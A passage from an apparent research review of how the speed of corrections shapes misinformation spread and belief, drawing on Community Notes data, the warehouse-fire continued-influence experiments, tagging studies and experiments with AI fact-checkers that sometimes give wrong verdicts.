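Notes on X give the best evidence from a system in real use. Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts for which somebody proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights to match the post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts until its note appeared. The difference between the two afterwards is their estimate of the note's effect.

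As a check, Slaughter et al. treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect in that hour. The method still assumes that posts with a displayed note would otherwise have continued in the same way as posts without one. These figures come from the September 2025 version of the article, before the journal issued its *Correction for Slaughter et al* (2026) in March.

Over the 48 hours after a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than they would have been without it, but total reposts, counted from the post's creation, were only 11.6% lower. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that about 25% of the reposts were still to come when the average note arrived. The same calculation works for quick and slow notes, and the last column of the table gives the result:

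| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| All notes | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |

For notes that appeared within two days, c falls fairly little, from about 50% to 39%, while s falls from half to a ninth. So most of the loss from delay comes from less of the audience being left, rather than from notes becoming less persuasive. However, the rows describe different posts. Posts that get a note within 12 hours may be more plainly false, or more popular, than those that wait two days, so the table does not show exactly how much a faster note would have helped on the posts that waited.

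Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) reached similar results with more data in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, the published version of their 2024 paper. They paired each noted post with a similar post that had no displayed note, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups. Notes cut later reposts by 61.2% and total reposts by 14.9%, which implies that about 24% of reposts were still to come when a note appeared. The 61.2% is higher than Slaughter's 46.1%, but it covers October 2022 to June 2024, and notes became more effective as the programme matured. For the four months that both teams studied, an earlier version of Chuai and colleagues' paper gave monthly estimates between 45.6% and 55.2%, similar to Slaughter's result despite the different methods.

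Notes also take time to work. In Chuai and colleagues' data, notes cut reposts by 36.3% in the first hour after they appeared and by 67.4% in the twelfth. A quickly fading post may therefore have nearly stopped spreading before its note has its full effect.

The overall reduction depends on how one averages. The 14.9% figure weights each post equally, and the median cut was only 10.1%. The cut in total reposts was 19%, since the average post had 1,792 reposts and would have had 2,222 without a note. The study may also slightly overstate the programme's effect. The researchers tracked each post for 36 hours and needed four hours of data before the note and twelve after it, which seems to rule out notes that appeared after the first day. Their main estimate covers 20,450 of the 36,082 noted posts. If the overall figure is based on the same posts, the cut across all noted posts is smaller.

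In the same data, notes had a median delay of 18 hours, and only 13.5% appeared before the post had collected half of its reposts. ISD also found a median delay of more than 15 hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. After 24 hours, the estimated reduction was no longer statistically significant. The two-hour estimate is an extrapolation, since only 5.2% of notes appeared within four hours and the earliest took well over an hour.

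Renault and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since halving later retweets cuts the total by 16% only if about a third of the retweets are still to come. The posts they studied may have spread more slowly or received notes sooner.

The small size of the effect and the low share of posts that get notes could also help explain why Chuai, Tian and colleagues found no significant drop in engagement from the programme's launch. A cut of 12–16% in the totals of noted posts is hard to detect because repost counts vary so much, and the effect was smaller in the programme's early months. Most misleading posts also get no note. In Slaughter's sample, X displayed notes on 17% of the posts for which someone had proposed one. If those posts would otherwise have received an average number of reposts, an 11.6% cut would reduce reposts across the whole sample by only about 2%.

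### Deletions and views

A note can also lead the author to delete the post, which ends its spread at once. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 needed for display with posts whose notes fell just short. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher just above that threshold. The odds that X had suspended the account or that the author had made the post private did not jump there, so the authors seem to have deleted the posts themselves in response to the notes. In a study by researchers at three US universities, authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose note stayed private, according to the University of Rochester. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a rise in odds overstates the rise in probability when deletion is common.

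Deleting a post raises c to 100% for that post, but it cannot change s. If an author deletes a post after three-quarters of its reposts have happened, the deletion prevents at most the last quarter. A wrong note that persuades an author to delete a true post does more harm than one that only puts off some readers, because nobody can then read the post and judge for themselves.

Reposts are also only part of the audience. In Slaughter's data a note cut later views by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, so about 41% of the views were still to come when the average note appeared, compared with 25% of the reposts. People go on seeing a post after most of the resharing has stopped. Noted posts averaged about 2.73 million views by 48 hours after the note appeared, and roughly 1 million of those came after the note. Very popular posts pull these averages up.

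A slow note can prevent only a small part of a false claim's spread, but more than a third of the views still come with a correction attached. Whether the correction makes those readers' beliefs more accurate is a separate question from whether they repost. Slaughter and colleagues also warn against assuming that a fall in likes and reposts cancels the effect of seeing the claim, since people can come to believe a claim they doubted at first.

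A very late note can bring a post new readers. Among posts that waited more than 47 hours for a note, later views were 13.6% higher than expected and later replies were 27.0% higher, although likes and reposts still fell. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that notes may draw attention to stale posts. The increase is small in absolute terms because such posts have few views left to gain. Still, correcting a forgotten post can do a little harm, especially if readers remember the claim better than the note.

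### Claims that outlast their first post

Professional fact-checks usually come later than notes. In *Political fact-checking efforts are constrained by deficiencies in coverage, speed, and reach* (2024), a study of the 2022 US midterm elections, Morgan Wack, Kayla Duskin and Damian Hodel found that half of the fact-checks came out four days or more after the false story first appeared, and that fact-checkers covered fewer than half of the prominent false stories. PolitiFact's check of the Los Angeles vote-count rumour came six days after the error. Going by the table above, only about 2% of a post's reposts are still to come after two days, so a fact-check that takes four days does almost nothing to limit the first post's spread.

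A claim can keep spreading after the posts that started it have died out. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' data, the largest burst of an incident contained 40% of its posts. Another 25% came after that burst, and the rest came before it. A correction made just after the main burst therefore comes too late for three quarters of the posts but before the last quarter. Larger bursts were also followed by more posts, so slowing the main burst should reduce later discussion too, provided that the link between the two holds when a platform intervenes.

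A slow check can still help in that later period if software reuses it. Slaughter and colleagues collected their data before X began putting existing notes on new posts with the same image or link, so their estimates leave out any benefit from this reuse.

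## What a correction still changes in people who already believed the claim

A typical Community Note appears about 18 hours after the post, when the post has already received most of its views. Some of those early readers believed the claim, so a correction that reaches them has to change an existing belief. Psychologists were studying how well such corrections work decades before social media existed, most often using a fictional story about a fire.

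### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, named the continued influence effect, in which people accept that a claim was false but keep reasoning from it. The students in their study read a booklet of reports about a fire, one report per page, and could not turn back to earlier pages.

In the story, an alarm comes in from a stationery warehouse. The fire captain thinks a short circuit in a closet started the blaze. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages describe oily smoke, intense heat, explosions and toxic fumes. In a second message, the investigator corrects the first, saying the closet had been empty before the fire.

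In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) describe an early version with 64 students in three groups. One group read the correction on the page right after the claim about the paint, another read it six pages later, and a control group read only that the closet was empty. After a ten-minute unrelated task, the students answered ten questions about facts in the reports and ten that required them to draw conclusions, such as "What was the possible cause of the toxic fumes?"

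The control group gave an average of 1.3 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. The group with the late correction gave 3.5 and the group with the immediate correction gave 4.0, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Over 90% of the corrected students accurately mentioned in one of the memory tests that the closet was empty, yet on average they still gave more of these answers than the control group did.

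### Two explanations

An older theory held that people draw conclusions from a claim while they believe it, and later fail to find and undo them all. On that theory, an immediate correction should leave fewer of these conclusions, because the reader has had less time to draw them. The students who read the correction on the next page, before they had heard about the smoke or the explosions, did no better than those corrected later. The two corrections were only minutes apart, however, so the result is weak evidence about a delay of a day.

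Johnson and Seifert favoured a different explanation. People build a mental model of an event's causes and effects, and a bare retraction leaves a gap in it. Without the paint, readers have no explanation for the fumes and explosions, so they keep attributing them to the paint. If this is right, a false detail that explains nothing should have little influence, and a correction that supplies another cause should work better than a simple denial.

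Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested both predictions. In one version, the paint and gas were on sale in a shop across the street. Students remembered the shop's stock but gave only 1.13 answers that blamed such materials, against 3.40 among students who had read and then seen corrected the claim about the closet. In a second experiment with 81 students, some of them also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums:

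| What the students read | Answers blaming paint and gas | Answers suggesting arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the closet, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Claim, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Claim, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson, no claim about the closet | 2.10 | 4.33 |

A denial alone barely helped, while a denial that gave another cause removed most but not all of the influence. Students who had read about the paint still mentioned it or the gas more than three times on average, whichever correction they saw, compared with 0.29 times among those who had never read about it.

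The other main explanation is that readers remember both the claim and its correction, but a question about fumes brings the paint to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. This explains how students could recall the correction when asked about it and ignore it when asked about something else. If the explanation is right, corrections should also weaken as people forget them, and repeating them or reminding people of them should help.

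Both explanations may be partly right, but they lead to different advice. If gaps are the problem, waiting can improve a correction even when the claim is already known to be false, because the true explanation often arrives later than the first grounds for doubt. The full vote data from Los Angeles both refuted the rumour about Spencer Pratt and explained the misleading screenshot. In Southport, the police could say only that the name was wrong, and readers who wanted to know who had killed the children had nothing to put in its place. A program could fill such a gap with a guess, but a wrong guess would replace one falsehood with another.

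### How large the effect is

In Johnson and Seifert's original experiment, students who had read the retracted claim differed from the control group by 1.52 standard deviations, a very large effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and found a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had never read about the paint gave the answers based on it 15.8 of the 60 points, about what an even split would produce. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave them 21.7. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29 standard deviations.

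The average influence that remains after a correction is much smaller across many studies. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not fully eliminate the effect of a false claim. The remaining influence was a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant. The warehouse story may be an extreme case, because its false detail explains everything that happens next.

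Their averages also hide differences that matter for speed. Corrections worked less well when time had passed between the claim and the correction, when people had already seen the claim several times, and when it had come from a credible source. On a platform these conditions tend to occur together, because when a rumour goes uncorrected for a day, many users see it more than once, perhaps from an account they trust. So although Johnson and Seifert found no benefit from correcting a claim one page later instead of seven, a delay of hours or days probably makes believers harder to persuade.

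The measured effect of a correction also depends on the comparison. Walter and Tukachinsky measured how much influence a false claim keeps after it is corrected, while other researchers measure how far a correction moves people from what they believed before. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found a moderate average effect on belief, a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up, but only 0.14, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, for claims from the real world. People have little reason to defend an invented claim they learned ten minutes ago. Political claims were among the hardest to correct, at 0.15.

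Psychologists still dispute how much corrections help. Chan and Albarracin (2025), replying to a critique by Butler and colleagues, defend a meta-analysis of science misinformation that pooled studies of debunking with studies of belief updating, belief perseverance and continued influence. The opposing view is in the critique's title, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. An average across such different studies is hard to interpret, because a correction can change people's beliefs a lot and still leave some of the false claim's influence behind.

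Short replies from ordinary users under false posts do even less. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a comment underneath that debunked the claim. The comments lowered belief by between 1% and 11%, and most of the reductions were not statistically significant. Adding a link to a fact-check did not clearly help. The researchers suggest that there was little belief to correct in the UK because most participants already doubted the posts, which would limit the effect of any correction.

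### Whether corrections backfire

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. This became known as the backfire effect, and for some years the possibility of it discouraged people from correcting claims. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that backfired. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, and that misperceptions persist more because the effects of corrections wear off than because corrections backfire.

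A related worry was that repeating a claim to correct it makes the claim more familiar, and so more believable. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, conclude from earlier research that it is best to restate a myth when retracting it, because people revise a belief most easily when they have the claim and the correction in mind together.

The worry that a correction may plant a false idea has more force for people who have never met the claim. Laurent and colleagues describe an experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group read only the correction, which mentioned the paint and gas that the closet had "reportedly" held. These people later referred to the paint and gas as often as those who had read the claim first. Connor Desai and Reimers took this to mean that the correction had planted the idea. Laurent and colleagues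 reply that people may think of paint and gas on their own, in which case the correction may have worked. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, a platform should be careful about sending corrections to people who never saw the claim.

### Tags before, during and after a headline

Brashier and colleagues tested whether a correction works better before, while or after people read a claim. In two nearly identical experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 36 headlines from social media from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Half were true headlines from mainstream outlets, and half were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had exposed. A control group saw no tags. The others saw "true" or "false" tags just before each headline, alongside it, or just after they had read and rated it. One week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

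| When the tag appeared | Change in belief in false headlines, in points on the scale | Change in misjudged headlines, true and false |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | +0.04 (not significant) | Up 6.6% in one experiment, down 5.7% in the other |
| Alongside it | −0.08 | Down 8.6% |
| Just after it | −0.12 | Down 25.3% |

Tags shown after the headline improved discernment most in each experiment, even for headlines that suited the participants' politics. Brashier and colleagues think a tag works like feedback on a test answer. People make a judgement, learn whether it was right, and remember the result, especially if it surprises them. People who saw the verdict first may have ignored the headline and so never stored it in memory as false.

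Tags shown before the claim worked worst, which supports the memory explanation of continued influence. If people held on to false claims because they refused to change their minds, those tags should have worked best, because there would have been no belief to change yet.

These experiments don't show that a platform should let people read a false post and correct it afterwards. Everyone in the "after" group saw the correction on the next screen, a moment later. Online, most people who read a post early never return to it. A note added later appears alongside the post, so new readers get the equivalent of the middle row of the table. Early readers get the equivalent of the bottom row only if they come back or the platform contacts them, and the rest get no correction.

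A tag shown alongside a false headline lowered belief by 0.081 points, and a tag shown afterwards lowered it by 0.123, about one and a half times as much. By this rough estimate, a late correction would need to reach two-thirds of the people who had already read the post to match a label that was there from the start. The share needed may be higher, because the difference between 0.081 and 0.123 was not statistically significant.

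Most of the advantage of tagging headlines afterwards came from true headlines, because a "true" tag raised belief much more when it followed the headline. X does not allow notes that merely confirm a post, so Community Notes cannot give readers this benefit.

Participants in the experiments rated every headline, whereas people who scroll past a post form a weaker impression. Brashier and colleagues expect that this would shrink the advantage of tagging headlines after people read them. On the other hand, half of the headlines were false. In a real feed most are true, so "false" tags would be rarer and more surprising, and people might remember them better. Research on classroom learning suggests that feedback sometimes works better after a delay, and Brashier and colleagues raise the possibility that corrections would too. However, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections weaken with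 delay.

In *Timing Matters*, Gunasekara, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 120 people rate false statements before and after watching two short videos, one making the claim and one correcting it. The correction came before, during or after the false video. All three timings lowered belief. Corrections afterwards worked best, as in Brashier's experiments, but corrections in the middle did worst. People can take in a tag beside a headline at a glance, but a correction halfway through a video interrupts it. The experiment was small, with about 40 people for each timing, and its participants watched both videos, whereas viewers in an ordinary feed can swipe past a correction that follows the false video.

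### How long a correction lasts

Even a correction that convinces someone may wear off before the belief matters. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) ran two panel experiments with 6,983 participants, questioning each person more than once. In the first, people read claims about American politicians that PolitiFact had checked, some of which were true. Their beliefs immediately became more accurate, but the effect had largely faded two weeks later.

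The second experiment used two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and the other about Kamala Harris's position on police funding. The researchers varied how long they waited before asking again. The corrections weakened after about five to seven days, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*. Some participants received reminders to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without a repeat of the fact-check, and they were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks. A summary of the research from Yonsei University, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), suggests that people had not necessarily forgotten the facts, which were no longer at the top of their minds. That is close to what the memory explanation predicts.

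A larger set of experiments, published by Coppock and colleagues in a 2023 article on the 2020 US election, gives a similar rate of decay. The article originally reported that two-thirds of a fact-check's effect remained after one week, and that half remained after more than two weeks. The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* replace those figures. Across eight experiments with 17,629 participants, 48.9% of the effect remained after a week. After more than two weeks the estimate was 34.3%, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero. Of the six corrections that Coppock and colleagues tested over the longer period, only one still had a clear effect, which had hardly faded.

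Other studies found longer-lasting effects. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports that in experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, a study of Americans' beliefs about immigration, reports effects up to four weeks after the first message, and longer-lasting effects among people who saw the correction repeatedly. These results conflict less than they seem to with evidence that corrections fade, because a large enough study can detect an effect that has shrunk to a third of its original size. How fast a correction fades also seems to depend on the claim.

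Corrections change feelings less than they change beliefs. In the corrected figures from Coppock and colleagues, a fact-check shifted people's ratings of the politicians and institutions concerned by 0.80 points on a feeling thermometer, a scale of how warmly people feel towards someone, which is about a thirteenth of its effect on factual beliefs. The false claims had moved the ratings by only 0.74 points in the other direction, so there was little change for the corrections to reverse.

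Because the effect of a correction fades, the value of publishing it early depends on when the claim matters. In Southport, a crowd attacked the mosque less than eight hours after the police denial, so a correction had to arrive quickly, and it hardly mattered whether anyone would remember it two weeks later. A voter who accepted the explanation of the Los Angeles count in June may have forgotten it by the November election. When a claim matters on a known later date, showing the correction again shortly before that date is worth more than publishing it a day sooner. By then there has usually been plenty of time to check it.

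The same memory that loses a right correction may also keep a wrong one, even after the platform has withdrawn it.

### Who sees a late correction

People who read a claim before it was corrected may never see the correction. Professional fact-checks mostly depend on readers seeking them out, and Altay and colleagues note that few people do. A Community Note appears on the post, where early readers can see it if they return. But many authors delete their posts in response to a note, which removes the note too, so returning readers find neither the claim nor the correction.

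X also contacts some early readers directly. Social Media Today (2023) reported that on 21 February 2023 Twitter began alerting people when a note appeared on a tweet they had liked, retweeted or replied to. X later extended the alerts to "even the most visible and highly-engaged posts" (quoted in Social Media Today), where a note has the most people to reach.

According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, X sends these notices only after a note has been viewable for 24 hours. The wait probably spares people from notices about notes that soon lose their "helpful" status, so X has again chosen accuracy over speed. Since the median note takes 18 hours to appear, a typical notice cannot arrive until about 42 hours after the post, when most of the reposting is over. Someone who learns that they shared a false post can delete their repost, but other people have already seen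 the post because of it.

Most early readers are never notified of the correction, because X notifies only people who reposted, liked or replied to the post. In the data from Slaughter and colleagues, noted posts drew more than 1,000 views for every repost. Likes and replies add to the number of people notified, and some views are repeat visits, but the total must still fall far short of two-thirds of early readers, the share a late correction would need to reach to do as much good as an early one.

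The people who engage with a claim matter out of proportion to their number, because someone who reposted it is more likely to have believed it than someone who scrolled past, and has also shown it to others. Replies are a weaker sign of belief, since many people reply to disagree. Musk has said that X will also send a direct message to anyone who interacts with a post that later receives a note, though Engadget reports that he gave no release date. Social Media Today points out that this largely repeats the existing notices. The messages may be harder to ignore, but they would go to the same people as the notices.

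X could reach more early readers by showing the note in the feeds of everyone who had seen the post, since it already counts views. This would include the majority who saw the post without responding to it, but many of them would have scrolled past without reading, and the correction would be their first real encounter with the claim. X already does something easier, which is to reuse notes on other copies of the same image. Someone who saw the first post without a correction may therefore see the claim again with one, getting the correction after the claim as in Brashier's experiments. A reader who has already seen the note gets a reminder.

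## What wrong corrections and missing corrections do to belief

The continued influence experiments pair a false claim with an accurate correction. On a platform, the correction itself is sometimes false, and readers who rely on it to learn the truth usually cannot tell. Several teams have therefore shown people wrong fact-checks and measured the effect on their beliefs.

### Fact-checks that are wrong

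DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. Other groups either saw ChatGPT's verdict under every headline, could click to see it, or saw a fact-check written by a person.

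ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It labeled three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The researchers suggest that the true headlines were more recent, so the stories were less likely to appear in its training data.

Seeing these verdicts did not improve discernment, which was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, while belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Its 18 correct verdicts on false headlines did not significantly reduce belief, perhaps because few participants had believed those headlines before. The size of the two harmful effects is uncertain because they are based on only four and two headlines.

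The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. These checks were always right, which explains much of the gap between human and AI checks. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers ran the human part of the study a year later.

Newer chatbots can search the web and make fewer mistakes, but people still follow them when they are wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans and chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One bot drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, and both began each answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a bot, and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both bots, and in the second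 people chose one. Between 80% and 91% of verdicts were right, depending on the bot and the kind of headline.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
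| False headline, bot says unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| True headline, bot says unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |

Trust fell slightly more when a bot wrongly called a true headline false than when it correctly called a false headline false. The bots' politics made little difference to how far people followed them. The researchers did not assign the mistakes at random, so the headlines the bots got wrong may have been ones that people were ready to doubt anyway. Participants also rated each headline twice within minutes, and some may have changed their rating because the experiment seemed to call for it.

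The two studies found opposite effects from uncertain answers. People were more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was uncertain about them, but trusted them less when newer bots called them "unverifiable." The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information about it, which sounds like mild support. A bot that calls a claim unverifiable after searching the web seems to have looked for evidence and found none. If so, a system that answers honestly in the first hour of a story can still mislead people through its phrasing and cast doubt on true reports as well as false ones.

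A wrong warning label can mislead people even without a chatbot's explanation. In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found that participants relied on the labels to decide what to trust, whether or not the labels were right. They argue that this habit is sensible because people have mostly seen correct labels written by humans. Someone who wants to discredit a true story can exploit it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites work by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously assigned labels made authentic content seem less credible.

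### Withdrawing a false correction

Suppose a platform labels a true report as false and removes the label the next day. The label was itself a false claim, so removing it is a correction and should have the usual problems of corrections. Some readers will never see the removal, and others will accept it but go on doubting the report. If this is right, even a corrector that fixes its mistakes promptly leaves some damage behind.

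No experiment seems to have attached a false correction to a true claim, withdrawn the correction, and measured what people believed afterwards. The closest work is on retractions in general. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis adapted a standard laboratory design for studying how people revise their beliefs. Participants' beliefs after a retraction still differed from their beliefs when they had never received the retracted information, and retractions changed beliefs less than new information that should have had the same effect. An earlier version of the work, *Learning versus Unlearning*, found that retractions were about a third less effective than such new information. The researchers think retractions are harder to reason about, since participants took longer over them and made more mistakes.

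If the same shortfall applied to the headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false, withdrawing the verdict would leave belief about 4 points lower than before, instead of 12.8. This is only a rough estimate, because the laboratory task has little in common with political news in a feed.

A false correction may also leave a smaller residue once it is withdrawn, because readers get back an account of what happened. In the warehouse story, by contrast, the correction removed the cause of the fire without replacing it. Once Grok stopped crediting "Edward Crabtree" at Bondi Beach, it could name the man who had really disarmed the gunman. An experiment in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, gives this some support. Over one week, people held on to a belief better when the researchers had affirmed a fact than when they had retracted a myth,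 although the advantage was gone after three weeks. A platform that withdraws a false correction should therefore say that the original claim is true, instead of silently removing the label.

A false correction can also damage a person's reputation, since a label that calls a witness's genuine video fake implies that the witness lied. *Did he or didn't he?*, a study of retracted allegations, describes mixed evidence on whether they keep affecting people's impressions of the accused. The evidence may be mixed because a retracted allegation keeps its effect only when it fits what else people know about the person. If so, a wrongly accused witness's reputation would recover least among readers who already had some reason to suspect them.

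### Doubt that spreads to true claims

People who learn that a source contains errors may also reject the things it got right. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses call this the tainted truth effect. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* summarises work by Echterhoff and colleagues in which people warned about a source's errors rejected some details that it had reported correctly. One explanation is overcorrection, in which people distrust anything that feels familiar but that they cannot clearly trace to the original event.

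In an online experiment in April 2017, researchers showed 434 American adults a four-minute video of speeches in the US House of Representatives and then a news article about them. Some participants next read a warning that part of the article was inaccurate. For one group, the warning was false because the whole article was accurate.

Without a warning, the accurate article helped people remember the speeches. On one set of nine facts, it raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 59% to 76%. The false warning cut that gain by 8.4 points, or about half. On the other 11 facts, it cut a gain of 15.9 points by 4.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The warning also raised how often people said that none of the offered answers was correct, from about 7% to 15%, and made them rate the article as less credible.

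The warning did not say which details were wrong, so readers could only distrust all of them. A correction that identifies the wrong details, as Community Notes usually do, should cause less distrust of the accurate ones.

Even accurate corrections can make people doubt true claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong simulated social media posts that contained fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news, or news coverage of misinformation, depending on the group. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, nearly all of these measures lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but mostly not statistically significant.

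Hoes and colleagues also tried gentler versions, such as fact-checks that focused on the claim instead of blaming the politician who made it, but these did no better. The researchers found little effect on trust in institutions such as the media. When they questioned participants in the United States again a week later, all the effects, both good and bad, had disappeared. A single exposure therefore seems to do little lasting harm. The experiment cannot show what happens to people who see corrections in their feed every day, whose doubt might not have time to fade.

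A corrector that makes readers more suspicious in general adds to their most common mistake, which is doubting true news. As He and colleagues note, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on news judgements, found that people are better at rating false news as inaccurate than at rating true news as accurate. Participants were more sceptical of headlines laid out like social media posts, with an image and an opening sentence, than of plain text. Readers on a platform are therefore likely to doubt a good deal of true news before any correction appears.

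### Claims that nobody labels

A missed claim may do extra harm if readers take the missing label as a sign that somebody has checked the claim and found it true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, first worked out why a perfectly rational reader might draw that conclusion. In a simple version of their argument, fact-checkers never make mistakes, the reader gives a headline a probability p of being true, and the reader thinks that fact-checkers have examined a share q of all headlines. If fact-checkers label only the false ones, then

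probability that an unlabelled headline is true = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

A reader who gives a headline a 50% chance of being true should raise that to about 53% on seeing no "false" label, if they think fact-checkers examine one headline in ten. If they think fact-checkers examine three-quarters, they should raise it to 80%. When fact-checkers also put a "true" label on the headlines they confirm, an unlabelled headline must be one that nobody has checked, and the probability stays at 50%.

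Their first experiment gave 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 in the control group to 0.187. Ratings of untagged headlines were higher than in the control group, at 0.229 against 0.220 for false headlines and 0.542 against 0.530 for true ones. All these changes are small, but the increases were about a third as large as the drop the tag caused. Of the participants who were asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

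The second experiment used a bolder label, the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture. The researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline and told them that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines.

| Headline | No labels at all | Only "FALSE" labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a "FALSE" label | – | 16.1% would share |
| False, without a label | 29.8% would share | 36.2% would share |
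| True, without a label | 40.9% would share | 44.5% would share |

When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared. People became slightly less willing than the control group to share unlabelled headlines, and 46.0% would share a true headline that carried the stamp. Wack and Warren cite other experiments in which confirming accurate content strengthened belief in it, and a four-country study in which people were more willing to engage with fact-checks that confirmed claims than with those that refuted them. Community Notes cannot use this remedy because X bans confirming notes.

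The size of the effect on a real platform depends on how much readers think the platform checks. Suppose that fact-checkers label 7% of false claims, close to what NewsGuard found for Community Notes on the midterm elections, and that readers start by giving every claim a 50% chance of being true. If readers know how low the coverage is, an unlabelled claim rises to only about 52%, and labelling reduces belief in false claims overall. If readers think fact-checkers examine half of all claims, an unlabelled claim rises to 67%, and false claims as a group become more believable than if none had been labelled. A platform with low coverage can limit the damage by telling readers how little it checks.

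Speed comes into this as well, because a false post counts as unlabelled until its note appears, which is usually after its busiest period.

Relying on a corrector may also leave people worse off when it is absent. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged news items about 21 points more accurately with an AI system's help. But their accuracy on new items judged alone straight after those sessions had fallen by 15.3 points by the fourth week, mainly because they missed more of the fake ones. Their unaided judgement before each session did not change significantly, so the loss may be a short lapse in vigilance. Even so, people who had just used a chatbot would be less prepared for a false claim it never sees.

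### Trust in a corrector that has made mistakes

The IFCN and Keith Coleman of Community Notes both worry that a bad correction makes readers distrust later good ones. Research on AI advisers suggests that this happens when people find out about the mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot built on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the chatbot either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Only some students learned the right answer after each conversation.

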